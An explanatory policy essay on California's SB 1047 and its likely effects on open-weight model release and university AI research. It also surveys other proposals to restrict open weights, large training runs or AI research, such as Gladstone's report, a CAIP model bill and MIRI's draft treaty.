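The ban on dangerous releases was the greatest obstacle to open release, and the June amendments made it stricter. Until then, a developer had to "refrain" from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly committee's staff noted that, according to Merriam-Webster, "refrain" could mean merely resisting a passing impulse, and they worried that a developer would only have to try its best not to release the model. They proposed a plain prohibition, which stayed in the bill.

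Suppose a company has spent $150 million training a model and wants to release its weights. It hires biologists and hackers, gives them the weights, and lets them strip out the safeguards and fine-tune the model on whatever they like. If they get no closer to making a weapon than they would with a search engine, the company records its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, completes its other paperwork, and releases the weights. Wiener told developers in his May letter that they were "in the clear" if testing showed no sign of extremely hazardous capabilities.

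A harder case is a model that does help the testers, but only with information they could have found elsewhere. The final bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources "other than a covered model". A textbook or a small open model would count as such a source, but a rival's covered model would not, even if millions of people had already downloaded it. The exclusion was broader before the June amendments, when a capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The committee thought this excused too much, and gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, whose maker might escape the law because anyone can pick up a knife. The narrower exclusion covered only information, so it did not protect the developer of a model that could carry out a cyberattack by itself.

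In the worst case, the testers get much further with the model than without it. A closed developer might still release the model behind filters, with staff watching for suspicious requests. An open developer can remove dangerous material from the training data and try again, but if fine-tuning still restores the dangerous ability, it has few other options, and publishing the weights would very likely have broken the law.

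Supporters of the bill accepted this. Wiener promised to protect open-sourcing "in the vast majority of cases", which allowed for exceptions. Mowshowitz wrote that the bill might prevent the release of some models or their weights, and that this was right. He argued that if the rule held back open models more than closed ones, that would be because open models were more dangerous. A developer that could not publish without negligence, in his view, needed a different business plan. He also thought existing law already made such a release unwise.

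His argument is strong where the danger is clear. Few of the bill's critics said a company should publish a model it knew would help people build biological weapons. They objected that a developer would rarely know whether its model was that dangerous, and would have to guess what a court might later decide.

### What counts as reasonable care?

Andrew Ng (2024), a computer scientist and prominent teacher of machine learning, wrote *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* while the perjury clause was still in the bill. He imagined someone who releases a model after taking precautions that seem sensible. Over the next few years, views of AI change, and an aggressive prosecutor persuades a jury that the precautions were not "reasonable". Ng predicted that some teams would hire expensive lawyers and that others would "simply refrain" from releasing their most advanced products.

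Wiener replied that developers already faced this risk under ordinary negligence law, and that the bill clarified their position by setting out what care meant for very large models.

This argument was stronger at the end of August than in May. Before the August amendments, the bill required a developer's plan to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. It specified only that this did not mean full or practical certainty, so it was unclear how much assurance was enough. The final text required "reasonable care", the negligence-law standard of acting as a prudent person would in the circumstances. That standard concerns the developer's conduct, so a developer can meet it even if its model is later misused.

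The final bill also listed factors a court should consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of other developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

The comparison with other developers could have counted against open release. Two of the three large models that Andreessen Horowitz named in its letter, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-4, were closed. If most comparable developers screen requests and ban suspicious users, an open developer's plan may look worse only because it cannot include those measures. The developer could reply that a court must judge care in the circumstances, and that a prudent person would weigh the benefits of openness. Mowshowitz was confident that reasonable care does balance costs against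 benefits. But the bill did not specify how courts should count the benefits of openness, and no court had decided such a case.

The science was also unsettled. The House Science Committee Democrats called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on "significantly underdeveloped". Representative Zoe Lofgren had made a similar point in a separate letter. Wiener (2024) answered her on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had just published detailed draft guidance, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House, and later an international meeting in Seoul, to do this kind of testing. He added that if legislators waited until standards were completely clear, they would never legislate.

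Mowshowitz asked what critics of the word "reasonable" would prefer. Legislators could have made developers liable for any catastrophe, however careful they had been. They could also have written a checklist of mandatory tests, which would have quickly gone out of date, or let a panel of officials decide. All three alternatives would probably have been worse for most open developers.

That is a fair defence of the drafting, but vague rules can still discourage open release more than closed release. A closed developer can quickly add a new safeguard if it learns that courts expect one, while a company that has published weights can only hope that a court will judge it by what it knew when it released them. The company also tends to earn little directly from giving a model away, whereas one that sells access can weigh its legal risk against its revenue. A small chance of an enormous judgment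 might therefore stop an open release, even if the company's lawyers thought it would probably win.

Brooks's prediction that "few, if any" developers would release open models seems too strong. The bill would have applied only to companies able to spend $100 million on one training run, and such companies are already subject to negligence law and employ lawyers to deal with it. The bill would have added a power for the Attorney General to sue over a careless release, a set of documents to use as evidence, and a duty that began before anyone was hurt. Those additions might have changed the decision about a borderline model, but they would have mattered much less for a model that had clearly passed its tests.

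Brooks also described the duty as a "guarantee" that nobody could misuse a model to cause $500 million in economic losses, and gave the example of messaging apps used for fraud. The final bill did not require a guarantee, and ordinary fraud by people using a model would not normally have qualified as a critical harm. The losses had to come from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be serious wrongdoing if a human did it. But the bill also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, a vague category that legislators never removed.

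Some paperwork would also have lasted longer for open models. Developers would have had to file a statement of compliance every year for as long as a model remained in public use. The maker of a closed model could end this duty by retiring the model, but people may keep using published weights for many years. Annual outside audits would have begun in 2026, and the text set no end date. Mowshowitz thought the cost was tolerable, citing a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000. That is half a percent of the minimum training cost, but an open developer might have had to pay it repeatedly for a model that earned nothing.

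### The letters from open-source groups

In their letter of 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face asked legislators to define "reasonable assurance", but the Legislature dropped the term instead. They objected to having to identify tests sufficient to provide such assurance, especially for derivatives. The final text required a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk, which is easier to meet. They wanted clear limits on the state agency's power to decide which models to cover, and the fixed dollar minimums set some. They complained that the bill's definition of an open-source model left out models published with legal or technical restrictions. The final bill had no such definition, and its duties did not depend on one.

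The final bill did not meet their main request, which was to divide responsibility among everyone involved in building and using a model, according to what each could do. The original developer still had to consider what strangers might do with the model, and people who modified it on a small scale still had no safety duties. This spared the people least able to afford lawyers, many of whom these organisations exist to serve, but put the burden on whoever published the model. After the Legislature passed the bill, Mozilla said it still feared serious harm to open source and asked Newsom to take that into account.

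The AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta, supported a veto. It said the bill would still, as it had warned in May, place undue burdens on open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models, and make people more dependent on proprietary systems. Its short statement did not identify any clause in the amended text that would have these effects. The Alliance was also not wholly independent of Hugging Face, a founding member, or of Meta, the company whose open models were most likely to cross the threshold.

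The coalition letter published by the R Street Institute had predicted the "phasing out" of open models near the frontier and blamed two features of the bill. One was the exemption that required developers to rule out misuse before training, which the coalition regarded as a demand for a guarantee. Legislators removed it in June. The other was liability, and only civil liability remained in the bill. After these changes, the prediction could have come true only if the most advanced models turned out to be dangerous, or if their developers could not tell whether they were.

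Even then, the effect on any given level of capability might have been temporary. The coalition called it "nonsensical" that one company could train a model above the cost threshold and fall under the law, while a competitor that trained a similar model six months later, at lower prices, escaped it altogether. As computing became cheaper, developers could therefore have published models as capable as those the bill had once covered without meeting any of its duties. This would have eased the restriction on open-source developers, but it also gave people worried about catastrophe a reason to think the bill too weak.

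## Would SB 1047 have restricted university research?

SB 1047 would have placed almost no duties on universities. A month of training on a well-equipped laboratory's 64 chips would have used about 1/1,500 of the computing power at the bill's threshold, and public universities such as UC Berkeley may not have counted as developers. The more serious worry was that the bill would affect universities indirectly, by leading companies to keep their largest models closed. Academics study the models that companies publish, and they would then have lost access to the weights.

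### What academics said about the bill

The week Li's essay appeared, AI researchers from seven University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill, along with postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. Extracts were published by CalChamber, the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, which was campaigning against the bill. The signatories expected companies to release fewer open models, which would hurt research. They also saw no scientific basis for forecasting AI risk and considered "near-term carve outs for open-weight models" insufficient. That last objection suggests they were worried less about the models they were using in 2024 than about those they would want later.

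Li's argument covered teaching as well as research. She wrote that computer science students learn by studying open-weight models, and asked how universities would train the next generation without them. She also feared that people would hesitate to build on a downloaded program if someone else could delete it. That fear depended on a reading of the shutdown duty that legislators had mostly ruled out in June. Li also had a business interest in AI. Fortune (2024) reported that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

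Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made a broader claim in a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She predicted that developers held liable for other people's misuse would "stop releasing open-source models", and said that most of the discoveries behind modern AI came from open source and open science. Her example was the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, which Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. But SB 1047 would not have restricted papers. It would have regulated people who trained very large models and made them available. Lofgren's letter warned that the bill would be bad for "scientific development" but did not mention universities.

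In September, several well-known academics signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. Most of its 228 signatories worked for start-ups, investors and technology companies, but the first three listed were the Berkeley professors Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would kill the open development of models, which he said was needed for AI research, "including work on AI safety". William Wang of UC Santa Barbara objected that it would divert resources from core academic programmes at University of California campuses. It is hard to see how, since the bill took no money from the university and allowed it to accept private donations for a public computing centre.

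The bill's sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers among its supporters. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "remarkably light-touch" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Their co-signatories were Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded the open-licensing organisation Creative Commons, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They noted that the bill required no licence, did not make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, and applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. They were responding to fears about start-ups, but the cost threshold protected universities even more.

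Bengio wrote separately that the bill would encourage research on AI safety. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus complained that Li had not made the $100 million limit clear when she said the bill would hurt academia. That was a little unfair, because her essay gave the figure and conceded that academic models fell below it. She was mainly worried about the models academics get from companies, and the bill's supporters said much less about those. They explained that nobody would have to shut down a downloaded copy, but not why companies would keep publishing models.

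### How far universities were from the thresholds

A laboratory that trained a model on 64 H100 chips continuously for 30 days would perform about 6.6 × 10^22 operations and spend about $92,000. These figures use the earlier assumptions for the cost of a covered model, that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The run would last about 2.6 million seconds and use 46,080 chip-hours.

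| | The laboratory | SB 1047's threshold | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, training a new model | 6.6 × 10^22 | 10^26 | about 1,500 times |
| Cost, training a new model | $92,000 | $100 million | about 1,100 times |
| Operations, fine-tuning a covered model | 6.6 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^25 | about 450 times |
| Cost, fine-tuning a covered model | $92,000 | $10 million | about 110 times |
| Peak speed of the computers, per second | 6.4 × 10^16 | 10^20 | about 1,600 times |

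The laboratory would have needed about 124 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A university would have needed some 32,000 chips to reach it in three months. The thresholds for fine-tuning were lower but still far beyond an ordinary research project, so a doctoral student who modified a downloaded covered model would have had no safety duties.

The last row of the table concerns a different set of rules, for owners of large computing clusters. Under the California Legislature's final text, these rules would have applied to machines connected by a very fast network with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and about twice as many at lower precision. The bill did not specify a precision, so the threshold was about 50,000 to 100,000 of the best chips of 2024.

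The owner of such a cluster would have had to check the identity and purpose of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to cut the customer off. Academics often rent computers from companies that own clusters this large. But a professor renting 64 chips would not have triggered the checks, because training a covered model on that many chips would take about a century.

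### Was a public university a "person"?

The final bill defined a developer as a "person" who trains a covered model. Its list of persons included individuals, companies, corporations, associations and several other bodies, and ended with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" implies that all the organisations listed before it are nongovernmental too. On this reading, private universities such as Stanford and the University of Southern California could have been developers, but public ones such as the University of California and California State University could not.

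A lawyer could have argued that the bill did cover public universities. The Regents, who govern the University of California, are legally a corporation, and the bill's list included corporations without qualification. The bill also required courts to interpret it "liberally" to achieve its purposes, and a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a state university trains it. No court had to decide the question. The more natural reading is that the bill excluded public bodies, but a university would have been unwise to spend $100 million relying on that reading.

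This matters for Li's prediction that the bill would cover universities if governments gave them enough money to train models on an industrial scale. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, had similarly told Fortune in July that public or philanthropic organisations might train covered models. The bill would certainly have covered the philanthropic organisations, but probably not the public ones. Li's prediction was therefore right about her own university but doubtful for Berkeley.

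A covered university could still have done its research, but it would have had to write a safety plan, test the model before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, and hire an auditor every year. Some of these rules would have fitted a university awkwardly. For example, the bill required the chief technology officer or a "more senior corporate officer" to sign the annual statement of compliance. But a university able to spend $100 million on one training run could also have paid for the tests.

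A few provisions would have helped academics. The bill protected whistleblowers at AI companies, including unpaid advisers who assess a model's catastrophic risks. A professor who tested a model for a company would have been legally protected when reporting a danger to the Attorney General. Companies would have had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with some redactions. Two of the nine seats on the board overseeing the rules would have gone to academics with expertise in AI.

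### Which research needs the weights?

Much research that uses AI does not require access to a model's weights. For example, a political scientist can use a closed model to sort 10,000 speeches by topic.

Interpretability research usually requires a model's weights. A researcher feeds a sentence into the model, records the numbers it computes along the way, changes some of them, and sees how the answer changes. A closed service normally returns only the answer, so only the company's staff can do this work on a closed model. Archived weights let scientists repeat an experiment after the developer has gone out of business. Some safety research also requires weights, such as testing whether a model's refusals survive tampering.

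Researchers can do much of this work on small models that SB 1047 would never have covered. But their findings may not hold for the largest models, where the dangers that motivated the bill are supposed to appear first. If the bill had discouraged the release of those models, the safety research its supporters wanted more of would have suffered heavily. This is the best of the academic objections. Gonzalez raised it, as did the coalition whose letter the R Street Institute published, which wrote that open models had played an "essential role" in interpretability and safety research.

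Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows how much universities depend on companies for large models. Its 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so eleven H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the model. The laboratory with 64 chips could run several copies. But whatever the law or licence allowed, the laboratory would have needed about 47 years to perform the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Meta used to train the model.

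Llama 3.1 405B was below SB 1047's threshold. In June 2024, a California Assembly analysis described the models the bill targeted as so advanced that "they are not yet known to exist". The bill would not have taken away any model that academics were then using. They would have missed out only if a company later trained a model above the threshold that it had planned to release openly, then withheld the weights because of poor test results or its lawyers' concerns.

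Even then, the company might have been able to lend the weights to a few university laboratories under contract, so that they could evaluate the model, instead of publishing them. The bill prohibited making a dangerous model available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use", which probably would not have covered such a loan. Loans would have favored famous laboratories with good security and contacts at the company, and a researcher who borrows weights on a company's terms is less independent than one who downloads them.

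### How much science uses open models

To measure how often scientists use open-weight models, Zackary Dunivin of the University of Stuttgart searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). "Solar" is a language model, but the word nearly always refers to the sun, and many papers mention GPT without using it. Dunivin therefore trained one program to recognise whether a name referred to a model and another to recognise whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it. The second program agreed with a larger AI model's labels about 89 percent of the time. A third program removed statements in which researchers disclosed using AI to write or edit the paper.

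That left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Dunivin divided them by whether they used one family of models, such as GPT or Llama, or several. Researchers who use one family usually use it as a tool for some other purpose, while those who use several are often comparing models.

In the first half of 2026, 44.0 percent of the papers that used only one model family used an open-weight family. Of the papers that used several, 87.2 percent included at least one open-weight family. The share of single-family papers using OpenAI's mostly closed GPT family fell from 80.9 percent in 2023 to 44.2 percent in 2026. So Li was right that academics rely heavily on models that others publish, and they rely on them more now than when she wrote.

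Researchers rely less on American open-weight models, though. Among papers that used a single model family in 2026, Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 22.0 percent, while Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS together accounted for about 11 percent. Chinese models made up about three-fifths of the open-weight use in those papers. Llama's share of single-family papers peaked at 12.0 percent in 2025 and fell to 8.6 percent in 2026. In papers comparing several families, its share fell from 58.7 percent in 2024 to 41.3 percent in 2026.

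Researchers in China drove much of the change. Among single-family papers for which Dunivin could identify an author's country, open-weight use rose by 23.1 percentage points between 2023 and 2026, and papers from Chinese institutions accounted for 10.2 of those points. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that papers with no apparent link to China used a Chinese open-weight family 9.2 percent of the time in 2026 and another open-weight family 18.5 percent of the time, a little over a quarter in total. That total is probably a better guide for a Californian university than 44 percent.

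The country figures are uncertain because Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. The study also overstates the need for weights by counting people who used open-weight models through a company's service and never downloaded them. It doesn't separate large models from small ones, so it cannot show how many researchers used a model near SB 1047's threshold. Dunivin could not tell why researchers chose the models they did, though he suspects that price, performance and language mattered more than a belief in openness.

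Still, the study weakens the "death knell" prediction. Llama lost ground in research without SB 1047, as scientists switched to other open models. If the bill had become law and Meta had become more cautious, many academics would probably have switched somewhat sooner.

The bill's effect on university research would have depended partly on how far it reached. Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell noted that it applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. That might have included some Chinese companies, although California would have found it difficult to enforce a judgment against them. In their letter of 19 August, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo argued that people could release a model in another state and Californians would still get it over the internet. The House Science Committee Democrats presented this as a reason to think the bill would not stop terrorists.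 It is also a reason to think professors could still have obtained models, since the bill did not prohibit anyone from downloading them.

The critics could fairly answer that American universities would then depend on Chinese companies, which can stop publishing weights at any time. A bill that pushed researchers into that dependence would have done some harm even if every laboratory still had a model to study.

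### What else holds academics back?

Academics were short of computing power long before SB 1047. Li herself wrote that students and researchers were already at a disadvantage to large technology companies in data and computing.

Public institutions are still discussing smaller sums in 2026. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that the California Community Colleges, the largest higher education system in the country, has asked the state for $21 million next year to develop its own AI network. That amount, for a whole college system, is less than a quarter of the cost of one covered training run. The University of California is considering a similar network but has not formally proposed one. It has also signed another agreement with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT.

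Such agreements give people a useful tool, but the company decides what they may do with it. This is a particular problem for safety researchers, who may need to send a model the kind of request that gets an account closed. College administrators told CalMatters, the news organisation that first published the KQED article, that they did not want to be limited to one vendor, and some technology leaders said in-house systems would save money and reduce risks to data.

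Federal money has become less dependable too. In a campus notice in June 2026, UC San Diego called the outlook for federal research funding "uncertain" and warned that this put research programmes at risk. Wiener had by then introduced a bill, sponsored by the University of California, to let Californians vote on a $12 billion bond for science and health research. In *A message to the UC community from President James B. Milliken*, Milliken thanked staff and students for supporting the measure and called it especially important because federal threats and actions had affected so many people at the university.

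SB 1047 never took effect, so its impact on university research can't be compared exactly with that of shortages of money or chips. But those shortages affect nearly every university AI laboratory, while the bill would have affected only laboratories that needed the weights of a model costing more than $100 million and could not get them.

### CalCompute

SB 1047 also contained a plan to give academics more computing power. It would have set up a 14-member consortium from universities, trade unions, public interest groups and elsewhere to design a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute. The state would have owned the cluster, preferably housing it within the University of California, and employed people to run it and help researchers use it. The consortium would have had to report by 1 January 2026 on the cluster's cost, who should pay for it and who could use it.

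Even opponents of the bill liked CalCompute. Lofgren supported it in both of her letters, though she noted in the second that its funding source was unclear. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* criticized legislators for reducing it to a "mere feasibility study" that might never lead to anything. The bill did require only a plan for the cluster, and even that depended on the Legislature funding it in a later budget. Newsom's veto therefore did not deprive universities of a cluster they would otherwise have had.

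California revived the idea a year later in SB 53, a narrower AI safety law. According to a California Assembly analysis, the cluster is meant to support AI research and safety testing. Li, who had helped lead the expert group whose report shaped the law, signed a joint statement welcoming its principles, according to California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for the cluster. The new provision, reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, is nearly the same as the old one, but it moved the deadline to 1 January 2027 and reserved four of the 14 seats for universities, other research institutions and national laboratories. As before, nothing would happen until legislators provided the money.

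The state left CalCompute out of its budget after a review in May 2026, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). A community group that had been working with the state's Government Operations Agency then formed a consortium itself, with the agency's approval. Its members include researchers from seven California universities, some of them from Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, which Li co-directed when she wrote against SB 1047. They are mapping which public institutions have computing power, which need it and how they might share it.

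In November, the Government Operations Agency recommended that California build CalCompute as a publicly owned cluster, partly so that independent researchers could test advanced AI systems and look for security flaws. It proposed funding the cluster through a surcharge on the fees AI developers pay outside organisations to verify their systems. StateScoop reported on 1 December that the consortium expected to publish its findings by 1 January. California has not yet funded the cluster itself.

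## Has anyone proposed banning open release or AI research outright?

Yes, several AI safety groups have proposed rules that would have stopped developers from publishing models like those already in wide use, and a few have also proposed limits on research. In 2024, a company working for the US State Department recommended that the government consider jail for people who publish the weights of powerful models. A draft treaty from 2025 would ban training any new model as large as the leading open ones of that year and restrict research into better training methods. None of these proposals has become law. Others who worry about catastrophe think these limits are too strict, or want release to depend on how a model performs in tests.

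### Proposals that would have caught Llama 2

In January 2024, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn surveyed safety groups' proposals and identified groups that had asked to ban much more than a few future systems (Ben's Bites, 2024). 1a3orn wanted to correct the reassurance, which users of open models often heard, that safety groups sought nothing broader.

The Center for AI Safety, whose affiliate later co-sponsored SB 1047, proposed special rules for "powerful AI systems" to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president on communications policy. A model could qualify if it took about 10^23 operations to train, roughly as many as GPT-3, had 80 billion weights, or scored above 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects.

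Meta had released Llama 2 in July 2023. The largest version has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training took about 8 × 10^23 operations, eight times the proposed threshold. 1a3orn concluded that the duties on powerful systems would in effect have banned the release of Llama 2's weights.

The threshold in SB 1047 was a thousand times higher. Open-source developers who remembered the earlier figure had some reason to distrust the bill's sponsors. But the change suggests that the sponsors had given up a great deal, either because they had changed their minds or because they wanted a bill that could pass.

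The Future Society, a think tank that advises governments, proposed rules for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations. Providers would have had to monitor these models continuously and be able to withdraw them after release, which developers cannot do once they have published the weights. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, wrote more directly that it was possible to prevent the release of a Llama 2, and added, "We need government action on this asap."

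1a3orn overstated one point by opening the survey with the accusation that many groups backed bans that would have "criminalized" publishing existing models. The passages that follow describe duties that an open developer could not meet, but none mentions a criminal penalty. Some entries also rest on a remark in an interview or a post rather than a draft rule, and 1a3orn acknowledged that not every safety group wanted such limits.

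### Jail for publishing weights

Two months later, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) recommended a federal agency with the power to license AI development, along with criminal and civil liability. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, produced the report after the State Department paid it to study the national security risks. The first page states that the views are not the government's. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reported from the full document that Gladstone also wanted authorities to "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail for violators.

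Gladstone gave examples of thresholds the agency might set. Mowshowitz, who later defended SB 1047, went through them in *On the Gladstone Report*. A developer that used at least 10^23 operations to train a model would have to check its score on MMLU. At 10^24 operations, or a score of 70 percent, the developer would have to protect the weights, because Gladstone regarded a leak at that level as irreversible and a possible threat to national security. Nobody could train a model with 10^25 operations or more.

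Mowshowitz used an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, which was then a year old, so the ceiling would have ruled out any new model on that scale. Models like GPT-3.5 fell in the range where developers would have had to protect the weights, as did some fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, which had scored above 70 percent according to 1a3orn.

One of Gladstone's authors replied to Mowshowitz that the numbers were only examples. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat them as proposals anyway, and that an example should be a figure its author would actually choose. He liked the plan's structure but not its thresholds. He doubted that publishing GPT-3.5's weights would do much harm. He thought limits on weights would in practice have to start at 10^26, and that the lowest realistic ceiling on training was 10^27.

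Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer, told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the company had spent a long time looking for ways to avoid recommending a ban. They were persuaded by how cheaply a user with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Greg Allen, a policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), thought it extremely unlikely that the government would adopt the ceiling on training. He also wondered whether banning open release would simply send developers to Europe.

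Federal policy has since shifted in favor of open release. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* encourages developers to publish weights and describes open models as essential for academic research.

### A permit for each set of weights

The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, wrote a bill that members of Congress could introduce. In its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the group tied the bill to the part of Gladstone's plan that called for a regulator. The provisions listed in the group's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) include civil and criminal liability and emergency powers for a new agency.

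*On the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes a bill that would have required the developer of a "high-concern" model to get separate permits for the hardware, the training, the weights and the deployment. Officials deciding on the permit for weights would have considered whether the applicant knew its customers' identities, could prevent theft, and limited access to people with permits of their own. A developer who lets anyone download the model can't do these things.

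For high-concern models, the bill's permit rules came very close to a ban on open release. The bill did not outlaw open release, and it exempted open-source projects from application fees. The agency could in theory have approved an open release, because the criteria were factors for officials to weigh.

The published bill would have restricted ordinary open models less than 1a3orn had feared. In January, 1a3orn reported that the group wanted to forbid open release above 3 × 10^24 operations or a score of 85 percent on MMLU. The bill exempted existing systems and imposed no duties below 10^24 operations, so a new model the size of Llama 2 would have had none. Above 10^24, developers would have had to register their plans and test the model every month. If it reached 80 percent on any of several listed tests, they would have had to stop training and apply for permits. More models would reach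 a fixed score like this each year as methods improved.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means the government blocks publication in advance, instead of punishing the publisher afterwards if it does harm. Mowshowitz complained that Cato reacts this way to everything, but he worried that because officials could consider an applicant's reputation, they might refuse permits to newcomers or people they disliked.

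Congress did not enact the bill. A year later, the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible AI Act (RAIA)* (2025) proposed a new version in which permits depended on audits by independent private firms.

### Limits on research

Gladstone also suggested that a federal agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though it conceded that this might harm American industry and prove unworkable. According to Mowshowitz, the company was concerned that such research often happens outside the major laboratories, and its examples included DPO and FlashAttention. DPO is a way of training a model on people's preferences, and FlashAttention speeds up a central calculation in language models. Academics at Stanford led the work on both. Unlike SB 1047, a rule against publishing such papers would have restricted university research directly.

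The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has proposed the strictest limits. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone built a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at every mental task) with methods like today's, it would kill everyone. They propose making it illegal to publish research into more powerful and efficient AI techniques.

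Their colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty with the same aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit training to 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would have prohibited both. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture had already proposed a worldwide ban on training above an agreed amount of computing, in much less detail, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023).

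The treaty would ban training, so it would apply to both open and closed models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using weights that were already published. The treaty would only prevent large changes to older models, by limiting further training to 10^23 operations.

A lower threshold in the treaty would matter more to universities. Any training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. The 64-chip laboratory that would have needed 124 years to reach SB 1047's threshold would reach this one in four and a half days. It would also have to keep its chips in a monitored facility, because the treaty allows no more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, anywhere else. The treaty provides for some exemptions, such as for safety evaluations and medical technology.

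Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a limit on computing would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without supervision. A single discovery can speed up this decline. The same researchers estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

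The treaty would penalize countries, first with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions and then possibly with action to disrupt a project. Each country would have to prohibit the banned work within its own borders. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

The table applies the proposed thresholds to three open models, as if a developer had trained each one after the rules took effect.

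| Model and training operations | Center for AI Safety | Gladstone's example | Center for AI Policy | MIRI's treaty | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 8 × 10^23 | "Powerful", with special duties | Must protect the weights if it scores 70 percent on MMLU | No duties | Needs inspectors' approval | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3 × 10^24 | "Powerful", with special duties | Must protect the weights | Monthly tests, and permits if it scores 80 percent | Banned | Not covered |
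| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | "Powerful", with special duties | Banned | Monthly tests, and permits if it scores 80 percent | Banned | Not covered |

### Prison terms in a bill about China

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its open model R1, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to cut American ties with Chinese AI, not to prevent a catastrophe. It would have banned imports of AI technology from China and joint AI research with Chinese institutions, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Read literally, the import ban could have sent someone to prison for downloading R1's weights.

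Hawley wanted to keep American money and expertise from helping China. His bill therefore had no computing threshold, and it could have affected a student using a small Chinese model on a laptop. Because researchers now rely heavily on Chinese models, the bill's import ban would have disrupted academic work far more than SB 1047 would have. Hawley's bill has not become law.

Congress has introduced many AI bills and enacted few, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. State legislators concerned about catastrophe have mostly chosen a milder approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers of the most advanced models to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

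### Release that depends on tests

Some safety advocates propose options between banning open release and allowing all of it. Özcan and colleagues suggest tiers, in which developers could share a model more or less widely depending on an assessment of its risks. They argue that a single rule for all open-weight models makes little sense, because some of the ten most downloaded open text models are about 400 times larger than others. They also object that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

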